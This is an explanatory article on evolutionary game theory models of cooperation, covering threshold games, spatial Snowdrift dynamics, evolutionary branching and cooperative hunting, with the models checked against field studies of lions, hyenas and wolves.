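Some tasks fail unless enough individuals take part. Souza and colleagues give the examples of building a church and piling up sandbags before a flood. In their threshold model, everyone gets a benefit b if at least M of the N members contribute, and the contributors share the total cost c. If fewer than M contribute, each contributor still loses c/M and nobody gets the benefit.

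Suppose a group of five needs three contributors, and c/b is again 0.5. A member's contribution decides the outcome only if exactly two of the other four contribute. This is unlikely when contributors are rare, because the effort will probably fail anyway, and when nearly everyone contributes, because it will probably succeed anyway. Contributing is therefore the better choice only when the proportion of contributors is in a middle range.

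In this example, the lower equilibrium, at about 21% contributors, is unstable, and the upper one, at about 83%, is stable. A population that starts below 21% loses its remaining contributors, as in a Stag Hunt. One that starts above 21% moves to 83% and stays there, as in a Snowdrift game.

Souza and colleagues proved that this pattern holds whenever M is more than one but less than N. Below a critical ratio of cost to benefit, the game always has one unstable and one stable mix. Above that ratio, contributors die out whatever the population's starting mix. The pattern also holds under different assumptions about what contributors lose when they fail.

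Requiring more contributors makes cooperation harder to start but can improve the result once started. If one member can do the job at the same total cost, only 26% contribute, and the group succeeds 78% of the time. When the job takes three, the group at its stable mix succeeds 96% of the time, and the average payoff rises from 0.70b to 0.86b. Cooperation can persist even when the total cost c is greater than b, because contributors share it. In the example, the stable mix disappears only when c exceeds about 1.24b.

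Even if most members of a group contribute, contributing may not leave an individual better off than not contributing in a group where few do. The same payoffs can also produce many contributors in one population and none in another, so a difference in cooperation between two populations does not show that their environments differ.

These results assume that each group is small compared with the population. If the group is the whole population, a contributor gives everyone the same benefit and ends up worse off than the defectors by the amount it contributes. Selection depends on relative success, so it then always favours defectors. Souza and colleagues calculated the direction of selection in a population of 50 and found that cooperation became harder to sustain as group size rose from 10 to 40. The church may be such a case, since the entire community builds and uses it. Souza and colleagues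 suggest that this is why communities often enforce participation.

### Playing with neighbours

In 2004, Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli found that cooperation in the Snowdrift game often declines when individuals interact only with their neighbours. Models of the Prisoner's Dilemma had persuaded many biologists that this arrangement helps cooperation.

Hauert describes the model as a grid of 100 by 100 sites, with one individual at each site. Each individual plays against its four nearest neighbours. The computer then picks an individual at random and compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen neighbour. If the neighbour did better, the individual adopts the neighbour's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference in their payoffs. Otherwise it keeps its own. In a large population where everybody can meet everybody else, this rule leads to the usual stable mix.

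In the textbook Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperators die out under random mixing but can survive on the grid if b is more than about 14 times c. In the Snowdrift game, the grid increases cooperation only when c is very small relative to b. With b = 4 and c = 3, 40% of a randomly mixing population digs, but only about 20% do on the grid. When c is above about 81% of b, cooperators disappear from the grid, although nearly a third of a randomly mixing population would still dig.

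#### Compact clusters and thin branches

Cooperators form clusters of different shapes in the two games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator benefits only from neighbours that also cooperate. One surrounded by defectors helps four neighbours and receives nothing in return, so cooperators survive in compact clusters, where few of them touch a defector. In the Snowdrift game, a cooperator gains even when it digs alone, so it can survive at the end of a thin branch of the cluster.

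With b = 4 and c = 3, a cooperator earns 2.5 from each cooperating neighbour and 1 from each defecting one. A defector earns 4 from each cooperating neighbour and nothing from defecting ones.

- The cooperator at the tip earns 2.5 + 3 × 1 = 5.5, while the defector just beyond it, which touches no other cooperator, earns 4. The branch can therefore grow outwards.
- A defector in a corner where two branches meet touches two cooperators and earns 8, while a cooperator in the middle of a branch earns only 7. The corner therefore tends not to fill in, and defection can spread into the branch.

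Cooperators therefore form a network of thin branches with a long boundary, along which defectors exploit them. *Cooperate with thy neighbour?* (Taylor and Day, 2004), a commentary published with the study, compares the branches to fingers poking into the defectors' territory.

Some EvoLudo simulations start with a broad, straight stripe of cooperators. At first, in both games, defectors cannot break through the straight edge and cooperators advance. Their advance makes the edge uneven, which lets defectors in. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the stripe then breaks up into compact clusters that wander, divide and sometimes vanish. In the Snowdrift game, cooperators send out branches while defectors eat into the stripe until only a skeleton remains.

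Hauert suggests that the grid model fits the observation that alarm calls are common among meerkats, which lose little by calling, whereas musk oxen, which lose a great deal if they give up a chance to breed, often escalate fights. This is weak evidence for the effect of neighbours, because individuals that mix at random also cooperate more when they lose less by it.

#### How strategies spread

EvoLudo reports that the result holds on square, triangular and hexagonal grids, and whether individuals update one at a time or all at once. But all these versions use similar rules, under which an individual can adopt a neighbour's strategy only if the neighbour has earned more.

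Hauert's 2006 study also used the Moran process, in which individuals reproduce with probability proportional to their payoffs. In the birth–death version, an individual reproduces first and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. In the death–birth version, a random individual dies first and its neighbours compete to fill the empty site. Even a poorly performing strategy can sometimes spread under either version.

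Each individual played in groups of five drawn from itself and its eight neighbours, and the benefits followed the model with the factor w. Hauert chose three sets of payoffs for which half of a randomly mixing population would cooperate.

| w | Cooperators on the grid, copying more successful neighbours | Cooperators on the grid, Moran process |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (volunteer's dilemma) | About one third | More than half |
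| 0.5 | About half | More than half |
| 0.8 | A large majority | A large majority |

In the volunteer's dilemma, changing only the way strategies spread reverses the effect of having neighbours. The table also shows that neighbours reduce cooperation less, or increase it, when extra helpers are still useful. Over the wider range of payoffs Hauert tested, neighbours reduced cooperation less under the birth–death version than under copying, and hardly at all under the death–birth version.

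According to Hauert, the last result arises because individuals competing for an empty site are usually on opposite sides of it, so the cooperator has not been helping the defector it competes with. But when an offspring directly replaces a neighbour, the two competitors have just played the game with each other.

Results in the Prisoner's Dilemma also depend on the update rule. For one set of payoffs, about a third of the population cooperated under copying, 18% under birth–death and 90% under death–birth. Hauert and Szabó (2005), in *Game theory and physics*, used a version of copying in which individuals occasionally adopt the strategy of a neighbour who is doing worse. With this rule on a square grid, cooperators survived only if b was more than about 48 times c, compared with 14 times under the simpler rule.

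The 2004 result therefore shows that fixed neighbours need not help cooperation, but it does not support a general prediction that they harm it in Snowdrift games. To predict their effect in a real population, a biologist would need to know whether individuals copy successful neighbours or inherit their behaviour, and, if they inherit it, how offspring find a place to live. The effect is more predictable in the other two games. In Hauert's simulations, the grid made no difference to by-product mutualism, and in the Stag Hunt it reduced the share of cooperators needed for cooperation to spread.

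### How a uniform population splits

The models above begin with separate cooperators and defectors. Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback (2004), in *The evolutionary origin of cooperators and defectors*, showed how these types can evolve from a population in which everyone initially makes the same effort. They used the continuous Snowdrift game, the graded version introduced earlier. If an individual makes effort x and its partner makes effort y, the individual earns

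B(x + y) − C(x).

Here B is the benefit and C is the cost. Hauert (2004), in *The origin of cooperators and defectors*, an online tutorial, works through the case in which both curves are quadratic:

B(x + y) = b₁(x + y) + b₂(x + y)² and C(x) = c₁x + c₂x².

Suppose that everyone makes effort x and that a rare mutant makes a slightly greater effort. The mutant does better if the extra benefit exceeds the extra cost, which depends on the sign of

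B′(2x) − C′(x) = b₁ − c₁ + (4b₂ − 2c₂)x.

If this is positive, effort increases over the generations, and if it is negative, effort decreases. It is zero at

x\* = (b₁ − c₁) / (2c₂ − 4b₂).

The population moves towards x\* if effort increases below that point and decreases above it, which requires 2b₂ < c₂. Once the population is there, a mutant with effort y earns more than the residents by

(b₂ − c₂)(y − x\*)².

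If b₂ is less than c₂, every mutant does worse, so x\* is an ESS. If b₂ is greater than c₂, mutants do better whether they work more or less than everyone else. The population therefore reaches x\* and then splits when

2b₂ < c₂ < b₂ < 0.

Biologists call such a point an evolutionary branching point.

#### A worked example

Let b₁ = 6, b₂ = −1.4, c₁ = 4.56 and c₂ = −1.6. Then −2.8 < −1.6 < −1.4 < 0, so the condition holds, and x\* = 1.44/2.4 = 0.6.

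When everyone makes an effort of 0.6, a little more effort adds 2.64 per unit to both the benefit and the cost. For a mutant that works at 0.7, a little more effort would add 2.36 per unit to the benefit and only 2.32 to the cost, so it gains by working more than 0.6. For a mutant that works at 0.5, a little more effort would add 2.92 per unit to the benefit but 2.96 to the cost, so it gains by working less than 0.6. Either mutant has a payoff 0.002 higher than the residents'.

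The population still moves towards 0.6 in the first place because when everyone's effort changes, the partner's does too. If everyone worked at 0.7, a pair's total would be 1.4, and a little more effort would add 2.08 per unit to the benefit and 2.32 to the cost, so selection would favour working less. If everyone worked at 0.5, a little more effort would add 3.20 per unit to the benefit and 2.96 to the cost, so selection would favour working more.

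After the split, the two groups move apart until one makes no effort and the other makes the maximum effort of 1. The payoffs between them are then T = 4.6, R = 3.44, S = 1.64 and P = 0, ordered as in an ordinary Snowdrift game. About 59% of the population works at full effort, and the average payoff is 2.69, down from 3.02 when everyone worked at 0.6. Selection still splits the population because each small step away from 0.6 benefits the individual that takes it.

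Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback called this outcome the "Tragedy of the Commune". Doebeli and Hauert suggest that it might help explain how division of labour evolves, and that it could cause conflict over fairness among people.

#### What the split depends on

With other curves, populations can evolve away from 0.6. If b₁ = 3.4, b₂ = −0.5, c₁ = 4 and c₂ = −1.5, effort falls to zero in a population that starts below 0.6 and rises to the maximum in one that starts above it. This depends on mutations having small effects. In a population at full effort, everyone earns 2.3, and a mutant that works slightly less does worse. But a mutant that stops working earns 2.9 and can spread. Gradual change can therefore leave a population with full cooperation even when a sudden switch to defection would earn more. The model suits traits that evolve in small steps, such as how much enzyme a yeast cell makes,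 better than decisions such as whether to join a hunt.

If both curves are straight lines, effort always goes to zero or to the maximum, and the population never splits. More complicated curves can combine a branching point with a threshold, or produce a high-effort group that settles below the maximum.

Hauert warns that the outcome is hard to predict by looking at the curves. In the earlier example of a stable moderate effort, the population also evolved to 0.6, but it stayed there because b₂ (−1.5) was less than c₂ (−1). A biologist who found either population soon after it reached 0.6 would see every animal making the same moderate effort. To know whether it was about to split, the biologist would have to measure whether the cost of extra effort levels off faster than the benefit.

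## Predicting when animals should hunt together

Living in a hunting group and taking part in a particular hunt are separate decisions. Sridhar (2021), in *Revisiting Packer et al. 1990*, interviewed Craig Packer about a study of Serengeti lions that treated them separately. Earlier theorists had tried to explain the size of lion groups by how much meat each member would get. Packer thought they were considering only food, when a female must also raise her cubs, defend a territory and guard against males that might kill her young. If lions live together for those reasons, a lioness may belong to a group that is too large for efficient hunting, and she must still decide whether to join each hunt or leave it to her companions.

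### Whether to live in a group

Consider food alone. Suppose that a hunt can bring down one animal worth V, that all n members of a group hunt and share the meat equally, and that hunting costs each of them E. If the group succeeds with probability Hₙ, each member gets HₙV/n − E on average, while a solitary hunter gets H₁V − E. The cost is the same either way, so the group does better only if

Hₙ > nH₁.

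A group of three must therefore succeed more than three times as often as a lone hunter. No group can succeed more than 100% of the time, so an animal that catches its prey in a third of its attempts can never gain by hunting in a group of three.

Adding more hunters who each try independently is never enough to beat solitary hunting. If three hunters each have a 20% chance of catching the prey, at least one of them succeeds 49% of the time, which is less than the 60% needed to match solitary hunting. Some of their effort goes into prey that another hunter would have caught anyway. They have to make each other more effective, for example by driving prey towards one another.

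The rule also assumes that groups and solitary hunters pursue the same prey, kill one animal at a time and spend the same effort. Creel, Goodheart and colleagues (2026), in *Prey depletion and the effect of group size on cooperative hunting*, list four ways in which group hunting can favour group living, of which the rule includes only the first: a better chance of a kill, larger prey, several kills in one hunt, and less distance travelled or energy spent per hunter.

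For example, suppose the prey is worth 100 units. A lone hunter spends 20 units of effort and succeeds 30% of the time, while a pair succeeds 50% of the time and each partner spends 10 units. The pair fails the test, because 50% is less than twice 30%, but each partner gains an average of 15 units and a lone hunter gains only 10. Comparing success rates alone can therefore miss an advantage of hunting together. Creel and colleagues note that biologists know less about how group size affects effort than about how it affects success.

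### Whether to join a hunt

An animal that stays in its group has to share whatever it catches. Suppose that two companions split any carcass equally, whoever hunted. One hunter succeeds with probability H₁ and two succeed with probability H₂. If neither is hunting, one of them gains by starting when

H₁V/2 > E.

If one is already hunting, the other gains by joining when

(H₂ − H₁)V/2 > E.

A newcomer would get half of any carcass even if she did not hunt, so her reward for joining depends on how much she adds to the chance of a kill. In the table, V = 100 and E = 10, so each hunter must add more than 20 percentage points to benefit from joining. The last column gives the payoff to an animal that leaves the group, hunts alone and keeps the whole carcass.

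| H₁, H₂ | R | S | T | P | Game | Average payoff at the stable outcome | Payoff to a solitary hunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.6 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 0 | By-product mutualism | 20 | 20 |
| 0.3, 0.4 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 | Snowdrift | 7.5 | 20 |
| 0.1, 0.5 | 15 | −5 | 5 | 0 | Stag Hunt | 15 or 0 | 0 |
| 0.15, 0.3 | 5 | −2.5 | 7.5 | 0 | Prisoner's Dilemma | 0 | 5 |

Animals can do worse in a group than the rule Hₙ > nH₁ suggests, because the rule assumes that every member hunts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two active hunters would each get 5, the same as they would get by hunting separately. But neither hunts, so each gets 5 less than it would alone. In the Snowdrift game, each animal hunts half the time and gets 7.5, but would get 10 if both always hunted.

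Full cooperation is the only ESS in the first row of the table, and the numbers needed are not extreme, although Oxford University Press' *Chapter 13 Web Topics*, an online textbook supplement, describes realistic models with this result as extremely difficult to find. With the same V and E, two companions with independent chances of catching the prey are in by-product mutualism when each one's chance is between about 28% and 72%. Above 72%, the second hunter is needed too rarely, and the game is Snowdrift. However, these companions would catch more food per head by separating, so the result applies only if something else keeps them together.

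The larger the group, the more a hunter must improve the chance of success to gain from joining. When n members share the carcass, the hunter must add more than nE/V to that chance. In a group of ten, with V = 100 and E = 10, a hunter would break even only if it raised the chance of success from 0 to 100%. A solitary animal would gain from hunting the same prey if it succeeded more than 10% of the time.

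### Packer and Ruttan's four strategies

In 1988, Packer and Lore Ruttan published a model that covered both decisions. It had four strategies:

- A cooperator hunts whether or not a companion is already hunting.
- A cheater hunts if it finds the prey first, but leaves the work to its companion if it arrives second.
- A scavenger never hunts, and eats from other animals' kills.
- A solitary avoids others and always hunts alone.

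Packer and Ruttan found that the evolutionarily stable strategies for hunting different kinds of prey depended on whether a hunt could yield one kill or several, and on whether a carcass was small enough for its captor to keep to itself.

| Prey | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| One large animal | Cooperation, if lone hunters do much worse and an extra hunter's contribution outweighs the temptation to hold back; otherwise cheating, scavenging or solitary hunting |
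| One small animal | Usually solitary hunting, unless lone hunters are extremely inefficient or the predators have to live in groups |
| Several small animals | Cooperation, if hunting together is at all more efficient than hunting alone |
| Several large animals | Cooperation under the same condition, although cheats and scavengers can do well if hunting is very costly |

#### One large animal

The four pairs in the earlier table show how these strategies compete for a single shared carcass. Suppose that everyone in the population lives in pairs, that both partners are equally likely to find prey first, and that a cheater arriving second never attacks. Cooperators are then stable if R exceeds T, and scavengers are stable if P exceeds S. Cheaters are stable if T exceeds R and S exceeds P, as in the Snowdrift game.

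In the Snowdrift pair, for example, two cheaters leave each hunt to whichever found the prey first, and both average 10. A cooperator among cheaters averages only 7.5, because it also joins hunts that its partner has started. A scavenger also averages 7.5, because nobody attacks the prey that it finds first. The cheaters' rule works like the snowdrift drivers' rule of digging only if uphill. Scavengers could spread, however, if a cheater arriving second will attack when its companion has not, because a scavenger paired with such a cheater would always have its partner hunt for it and would average 15.

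Solitary hunting undermines most of these outcomes. In the Snowdrift pair, a solitary gets 20, twice as much as a cheater. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it gets 5 while scavengers get nothing. In the by-product mutualism pair, solitaries and cooperators both get 20. Cooperators do better than solitaries only in the Stag Hunt, where they get 15 and a solitary breaks even. Packer and Ruttan identified this situation as favourable to cooperative hunting of a single large animal, because a lone hunter is so much less effective. But a population of scavengers can resist cooperators there too, since a lone cooperator loses 5 by hunting for both.

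#### One small animal

If the captor can eat the whole catch, an idle companion gets nothing, so cheating and scavenging do badly. Even so, hunting together can be worse than hunting alone. Suppose the prey is worth 40, the effort of hunting reduces each hunter's payoff by 3, and the chance of a kill is 30% for one hunter and 50% for two. If two animals chase the prey and are equally likely to catch it, each averages 7. An animal hunting alone averages 9, so each would do better by leaving.

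If the predators have to live together, each can either chase the prey for an average payoff of 7 or stand by and get nothing, so both chase it. This fits Packer and Ruttan's exception for animals confined to groups. Each hunter lowers the other's average payoff from 9 to 7, though an observer might see the joint hunt as cooperation.

#### Several animals

When each predator can make its own kill, the group does not have to divide one carcass. If a companion raises an individual's chance of catching something from 30% to 35%, and hunting together has no added disadvantage, it is better than hunting alone. If the pair had to share a single carcass, they would need to succeed more than 60% of the time for hunting together to be better.

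An animal that holds back from a hunt gives up its own chance of a kill. If the prey is large, it may still eat some of a companion's catch, much as failed hunters do in Király and colleagues' stalk-or-chase model. Scavenging this way can be worthwhile, but only if avoiding the hunt saves the animal more than it loses by not making a kill.

Packer and Ruttan found few clear examples of animals hunting several prey more efficiently together than alone. They thought such group hunts resulted more often from existing social bonds than from selection for cooperative hunting.

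### How success should change with group size

The model also predicts how hunting success changes with group size. *The Effect of Prey Size on Emergent Predator Group Sizes* (Botha, Cornets de Groot and colleagues, 2019) reproduces a graph from Packer and Ruttan that compares a group of cooperators with a group of cheaters. Only one animal hunts in a group of cheaters, so a larger group succeeds no more often than a lone hunter, whereas each additional cooperator is another hunter. The field data on the graph lay between the two predictions, which Botha and colleagues took as a sign that individuals sometimes hunt and sometimes hold back.

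This is a reasonable interpretation, but the same pattern could appear if every animal hunted and they got in each other's way, or if the number of hunters depended on how much each one stood to gain. For example, suppose the prey is worth 1,000, an animal loses 10 by hunting, and each hunter has an independent 30% chance of success. In a group of n, hunting is then worthwhile if it adds more than n percentage points to the chance of a kill.

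| Group size | Success if all hunt | Success if one hunts | Number for whom hunting is worthwhile | Success with that number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 30% | 2 | 51% |
| 5 | 83% | 30% | 5 | 83% |
| 7 | 92% | 30% | 5 | 83% |
| 10 | 97% | 30% | 4 | 76% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 30% | 2 | 51% |

The fifth hunter adds 7.2 percentage points to the chance of success and the sixth adds 5.0, so in a group of seven, five animals hunt and two wait. In a group of twenty, each animal's share is so small that only two gain by hunting. The chance of success therefore rises and then falls as group size increases, even though no hunter hinders another.

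When prey is easier to catch, the group's chance of success should level off with fewer hunters. If each hunter had an 80% chance of making a kill, a second would add 16 percentage points to the group's chance and a third only 3.2. In a group of five, two animals would then hunt, compared with all five when the individual chance is 30%. The model therefore predicts more free-riding on easy prey, even when the carcass is worth the same.

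To tell reluctance from interference, an observer has to count the animals that took part in each hunt, which is often impossible at night. Packer told Sridhar that he and David Scheel often knew how much a group had eaten but not how many lions had hunted. Such records can show whether an animal eats more in a group, but not whether it gained by joining a hunt.

### Keeping meat from animals that did not hunt

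In 1994, Christophe Boesch, who studied chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Côte d'Ivoire, set out two conditions for stable cooperative hunting. First, lone hunters must have a low success rate that rises as more hunters join, because hunters who did well alone would have little reason to share. Second, something must limit how much meat non-hunters get, or they would have little reason to hunt.

Limiting access to meat can change the game even if no animal becomes a better hunter. Suppose that, in the earlier pairs with V = 100 and E = 10, a companion that did not hunt gets only 20% of the carcass. Two hunters still share equally, so R stays the same.

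| H₁, H₂ | R | S | T | P | Game with equal shares | Game when a non-hunter gets 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.4 | 10 | 14 | 6 | 0 | Snowdrift | By-product mutualism |
| 0.15, 0.3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | Prisoner's Dilemma | By-product mutualism |
| 0.1, 0.5 | 15 | −2 | 2 | 0 | Stag Hunt | Stag Hunt |

In the first two rows, both animals hunt once a non-hunter's share falls below a third. Excluding non-hunters does not start cooperation in the Stag Hunt, because a lone hunter that keeps the whole carcass still only breaks even. The low solitary success that Boesch requires discourages animals from leaving, but if it is too low, no animal gains by being the first to hunt.

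Boesch's other condition is still needed when non-hunters are excluded from the meat. In the first row, two hunters now each get 10, but either would get 20 by hunting away from the group. The restriction on meat makes them both hunt, but it doesn't give them a reason to stay together, so they would need some other reason to do so.

The calculation also assumes that keeping others away from a carcass takes no effort. If hunters have to fight for the meat, their payoff from hunting is lower. In a larger group, one hunter's defence of the carcass may also protect the others' shares, so they have a reason to leave the defence to that hunter. Boesch's condition is easiest to meet where animals already divide meat according to who hunted, as he reported for the Taï chimpanzees.

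### Learning to hunt big prey together

Packer and Ruttan's analysis shows which strategies would last once they were common, but not how they would become common. Borofsky, Feldman and Ram (2022) raised this objection in *Cultural transmission, competition for prey, and the evolution of cooperative hunting* and modelled how cooperative hunting might spread from a few individuals.

In the model, a predator learns from its parent either to hunt small prey alone or to cooperate by hunting big prey with a partner. It then meets another adult at random. One of the two, chosen by a coin toss, demonstrates its behaviour, and the other copies it with probability H (here the chance of learning, not of a kill). Two cooperators catch big prey and share it, but a cooperator whose partner hunts small prey catches nothing. When both kinds of prey are plentiful, half of a big animal is worth more than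 a small one, so the game begins as a Stag Hunt.

Copying does not directly make cooperation more common, because cooperators learn to hunt alone as often as solitary hunters learn to cooperate. What it does is make partners more alike. If a share p of the predators cooperate, the chance that a cooperator ends up with a cooperating partner is

p + H(1 − p).

When only 1% of predators cooperate, the chance that a cooperator's partner also cooperates is 1% without copying, but about 50% if H is 0.5. Copying at this level therefore halves a rare cooperator's risk of having nobody to hunt with.

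Hunting also affects prey populations. Suppose a big animal is worth 10 and a small one 4, and small prey become half as common when every predator hunts them. Hunting small prey then yields 2 on average. A rare cooperator gets half of a big animal, worth 5, if its partner also cooperates. This happens with probability H, so the cooperator gets 5H on average, and cooperation spreads when H is above 0.4.

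Whether cooperation takes over depends on how much the predators deplete the big prey. If cooperative hunting by the whole population would reduce big prey by 10%, each cooperator would get 4.5. A predator that switched to small prey, which nobody else would be hunting, would get only 4, so everyone cooperates. If cooperative hunting by the whole population would reduce big prey by 30%, each cooperator would get only 3.5, and some predators would do better by returning to small prey. With H at 0.5, the population settles at about 82% cooperators, and big prey are 20% less common than without hunting.

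Without copying, cooperation could never spread from a few individuals. With 10% depletion, it would take over only if about 73% of predators already cooperated, and with 30% depletion it would die out however common it was at first.

In the published version, Borofsky, Feldman and Ram (2024) found that rare cooperators can also succeed if predators interact with their siblings. Siblings are likely to have learned the same behaviour from their parents, which helps cooperators find one another. Copying is therefore not the only way to solve the problem of finding a partner.

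Borofsky and colleagues also found that a tendency toward more frequent copying spreads in any population with a stable mixture of cooperative and solitary hunters. Copying helps cooperators find partners and doesn't harm solitary hunters. This might change if copiers stole the demonstrator's prey.

The conclusion that cooperation needs such help depends on assuming that a lone cooperator catches nothing. In the by-product mutualism and Snowdrift pairs above, S exceeds P, so hunting can spread without copying. The model fits prey that an animal cannot catch alone. Killer whales that wash seals off ice floes are a plausible example, since one or two whales rarely make a big enough wave. However, nobody has directly observed them learning the technique from each other.

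The model also leaves out free-riders, because in it a predator that does not help hunt the big prey never eats any of it. It therefore explains how hunters might find partners, but not what would stop an animal from joining a successful group just to eat the meat.

Botha and colleagues simulated predators that learned from experience. Each predator compared its average gain from recent joint hunts with the value of a small animal that it could always catch alone. If joint hunts had averaged 6 and the small animal was worth 2, it chose to hunt jointly 75% of the time. Larger prey led to more joint hunting and larger groups. The learning rule explains much of this result, because it makes joint hunting more likely whenever its average return increases. The rule also lets the predator in this example keep choosing the worse option a quarter of the time, so the simulation does not show which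 behaviour would be evolutionarily stable.

Both models predict that predators should hunt together more when large prey becomes available. Borofsky and colleagues suggest looking for this in Arabian wolves, which hunt in groups of only two to four. Other researchers have attributed these small groups to the loss of large prey and the abundance of human rubbish. Conservationists began reintroducing the Asiatic wild ass to Israel in 1983, and the population is now established. If the wolves can learn to hunt the asses together, their packs should get larger.

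## Testing the predictions on wild hunts

If Arabian wolves learn to hunt wild asses, their packs could grow even if only a few wolves make the kills and the rest follow and eat. Larger packs alone would therefore not show that the wolves cooperate. To tell by-product mutualism from a Snowdrift game, an observer has to know which animals hunted, what they lost by hunting and how much each one ate. *Cooperative Hunting Roles Among Tai Chimpanzees* (Boesch, 2002) explained that few researchers had tested models of cooperation on animals, because it is hard to measure what every participant would gain from each possible strategy. Most field studies measure some of these things and infer the rest.

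### Which lions take part

In *Group hunting behaviour of lions*, Scheel and Packer used a statistical model to estimate which of three strategies each Serengeti lion followed. "Refraining" lions stayed out of the hunt. "Conforming" and "pursuing" lions were both active, but differed in whether everyone in their group behaved alike. Males often refrained. Females refrained mainly when the prey was a species that a single lioness can often catch, and were more active against zebra and buffalo.

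These results fit a Snowdrift game for easy prey, and either by-product mutualism or a Stag Hunt for harder prey. But Scheel and Packer saw too few kills to check whether extra hunters improved the chance of success. Buffalo are large as well as hard to catch, so lions might join a buffalo hunt because there is more meat to share, even if a lone hunter would do fairly well. To separate the effect of prey size from that of difficulty, a researcher would need to compare prey of similar size that differ in how hard they are to catch.

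In *Cooperative hunting in lions*, Stander (1992) found much more teamwork in Etosha National Park, Namibia. Stander followed four prides between 1984 and 1988, mostly at night, and analysed 486 coordinated hunts. Some lionesses, the "wings", circled the prey, while others, the "centres", waited for it to run towards them. Each lioness tended to take the same position from hunt to hunt, and every lioness in the group took part in every hunt. The pride that Stander watched most succeeded in 17% of hunts when more than half the lionesses were in their usual positions, and in 7% when fewer were.

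The lionesses also adjusted to each other. In 145 hunts by the same two lionesses, one's position depended on the other's, so the prey usually ended up between them. A third lioness normally hunted on the right when the pride's regular left wing was present, but more often on the left when she was absent. This is much better evidence of coordination than several lions hunting in the same place, because lions that ignored one another would have no reason to switch sides.

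The Etosha hunts also show how easily an observer can mistake a hunter for a free-rider. Wings stalked about 320 metres on average and centres only 30, but in the most closely watched pride, centres made 34 captures and wings made 26. A researcher who measured distance alone would wrongly conclude that the centres were leaving the work to others. Unlike the centres, Scheel and Packer's refraining lions also stayed out of the final stages of the hunt. Even so, it would be hard to tell a lioness holding back from one waiting in ambush for prey that never came her way.

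Stander's sampling method weakens the finding that every lioness took part. A hunt entered the sample only if all the lionesses stared alertly at the prey and at least some of them stalked it. This excluded any hunt in which even one lioness ignored the prey. The 486 hunts are therefore good evidence of how lionesses divide the work once they are all paying attention, but they cannot show how often a lioness leaves the hunting to her companions.

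### Why Etosha and the Serengeti differ

Lone lions in parts of East Africa catch prey in 11% to 29% of hunts. In Etosha, where prey is sparse and the plains offer little cover, Stander found that lone lionesses caught large or fast prey in only 2.3% of hunts. Packer and Ruttan's model predicts more cooperation where lone hunters do badly, so the difference between the two populations is in the predicted direction.

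The difference is large enough to affect whether hunting together provides more food. Etosha lionesses hunted in groups that averaged 3.6. If a group of that size shared each carcass equally, it would have to succeed in about 8% of hunts for each lioness to get as much as she could alone. Coordinated hunts succeeded 27% of the time, and hunts of all kinds averaged 15%. For the Serengeti, Creel and colleagues cite older records of 82 kills in 273 group hunts (30%) and 37 kills in 249 solitary hunts (15%). At these rates, each member of a pair would get about as much as a solitary lion, and each member of a trio would get less. This comparison is only rough because the Serengeti figures combine groups of different sizes and probably different prey.

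The Etosha hunts are most naturally interpreted as a Stag Hunt. Suppose that four lionesses share any carcass. If one hunts while the others rest, and she succeeds 2.3% of the time, she gains about 0.6% of a carcass per attempt, which is unlikely to make up for the energy used in a long stalk. Her contribution can be much more valuable when others are also hunting. An ambush produced 73% of captures of large or fast prey, and it needs one lioness to move the prey and another to be waiting.

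Stander did not measure what a lioness would have gained by staying out of the hunt, so this remains an inference. Other lionesses often began feeding before the prey was dead, which suggests that an idle one could have eaten too. Taking part may also have carried little risk. Stander saw no visible injuries to hunters in 63 kills of adult springbok, and minor injuries in only two of 25 kills of larger prey. If the effort and risk of stalking are low enough, even a small chance of success can make it worthwhile, and the game becomes by-product mutualism.

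In Etosha, the average hunting group was smaller than four, and success rose gradually as groups grew from one lioness to seven. Some theorists instead treat lion hunts as an all-or-nothing task. *Beneficial laggards* (2010), a modelling study, suggests that about four to seven lions must work together to surround difficult prey, which is too strict a requirement for Etosha. A single lioness did the killing in all but four of the 156 captures that Stander observed. The others helped to catch the prey and were rarely needed to hold it down.

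Two populations are too few to establish that low solitary success causes cooperation. Etosha and the Serengeti also differ in prey and cover, and the researchers used different definitions of a hunt. The contrast between easy and hard prey within the Serengeti is better evidence, because the population and the definitions were the same.

### How many animals are in the group?

Suppose a pride has twelve lionesses, five of them are out together, and two of those five kill a zebra with 100 kilograms of meat. That is 50 kilograms per hunter, 20 kilograms per lioness at the carcass and about 8 kilograms per member of the pride. A researcher should use the number that ate to judge whether the hunt fed the lionesses well, but must use the number that hunted to judge whether a second hunter was useful. Pride size is the wrong measure for both purposes, but Boesch noted that most lion studies had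 used the size of the group instead of the number of hunters.

Packer, Scheel and Pusey (1990), in *Why lions form groups*, compared how much food female lions in the Serengeti got when foraging in groups of different sizes. When prey was scarce, females got the most food either alone or in groups of five or six. When prey was plentiful, group size made no significant difference. If food determined how lions group, then when prey was scarce, females from prides with fewer than five females should have foraged alone, and those from larger prides should have foraged alone or in groups of five or six. Radio-collared females did not follow this pattern. The study is strong evidence that feeding success does not fully explain how lions group, but it does not show which game they play once a hunt begins.

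The University of Guelph's *The Secret Lives of Serengeti Lions* (2026) describes a more recent study in which John Fryxell's team used 12 years of data on the hunting groups of radio-collared females to model how changes in grouping would affect hunts for wildebeest. In the model, large prides could feed themselves because they divided into smaller hunting groups, not because they cooperated during the hunt. A biologist who plotted food against pride size could easily mistake this benefit of splitting up for a benefit of teamwork.

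Results also vary between populations of the same species. Creel and colleagues report that spotted hyenas hunting wildebeest calves in Tanzania's Ngorongoro Crater succeeded in 15% of solitary hunts and 74% of group hunts. By the rule for a single shared carcass, groups of up to four would do better than solitary hyenas. But in the Kalahari, hyenas hunting gemsbok and wildebeest had the same success at every group size, so a larger group would divide the same amount of meat among more animals.

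### Wolves that hold back from elk

*Differential wolf pack size persistence and the role of risk* (2016) defines a wolf hunting group as the pack members that are "at least superficially participating" in a hunt. The group can therefore include wolves that run with the others but do very little.

MacNulty, Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Nonlinear effects of group size on the success of wolves hunting elk*, tried to detect this. They observed 94 recognisable wolves in Yellowstone National Park between 1995 and 2003, and analysed 469 encounters with elk. They divided each hunt into three tasks: attacking the elk, selecting one of them, and seizing it. For each task they recorded which wolves took part and whether the group succeeded.

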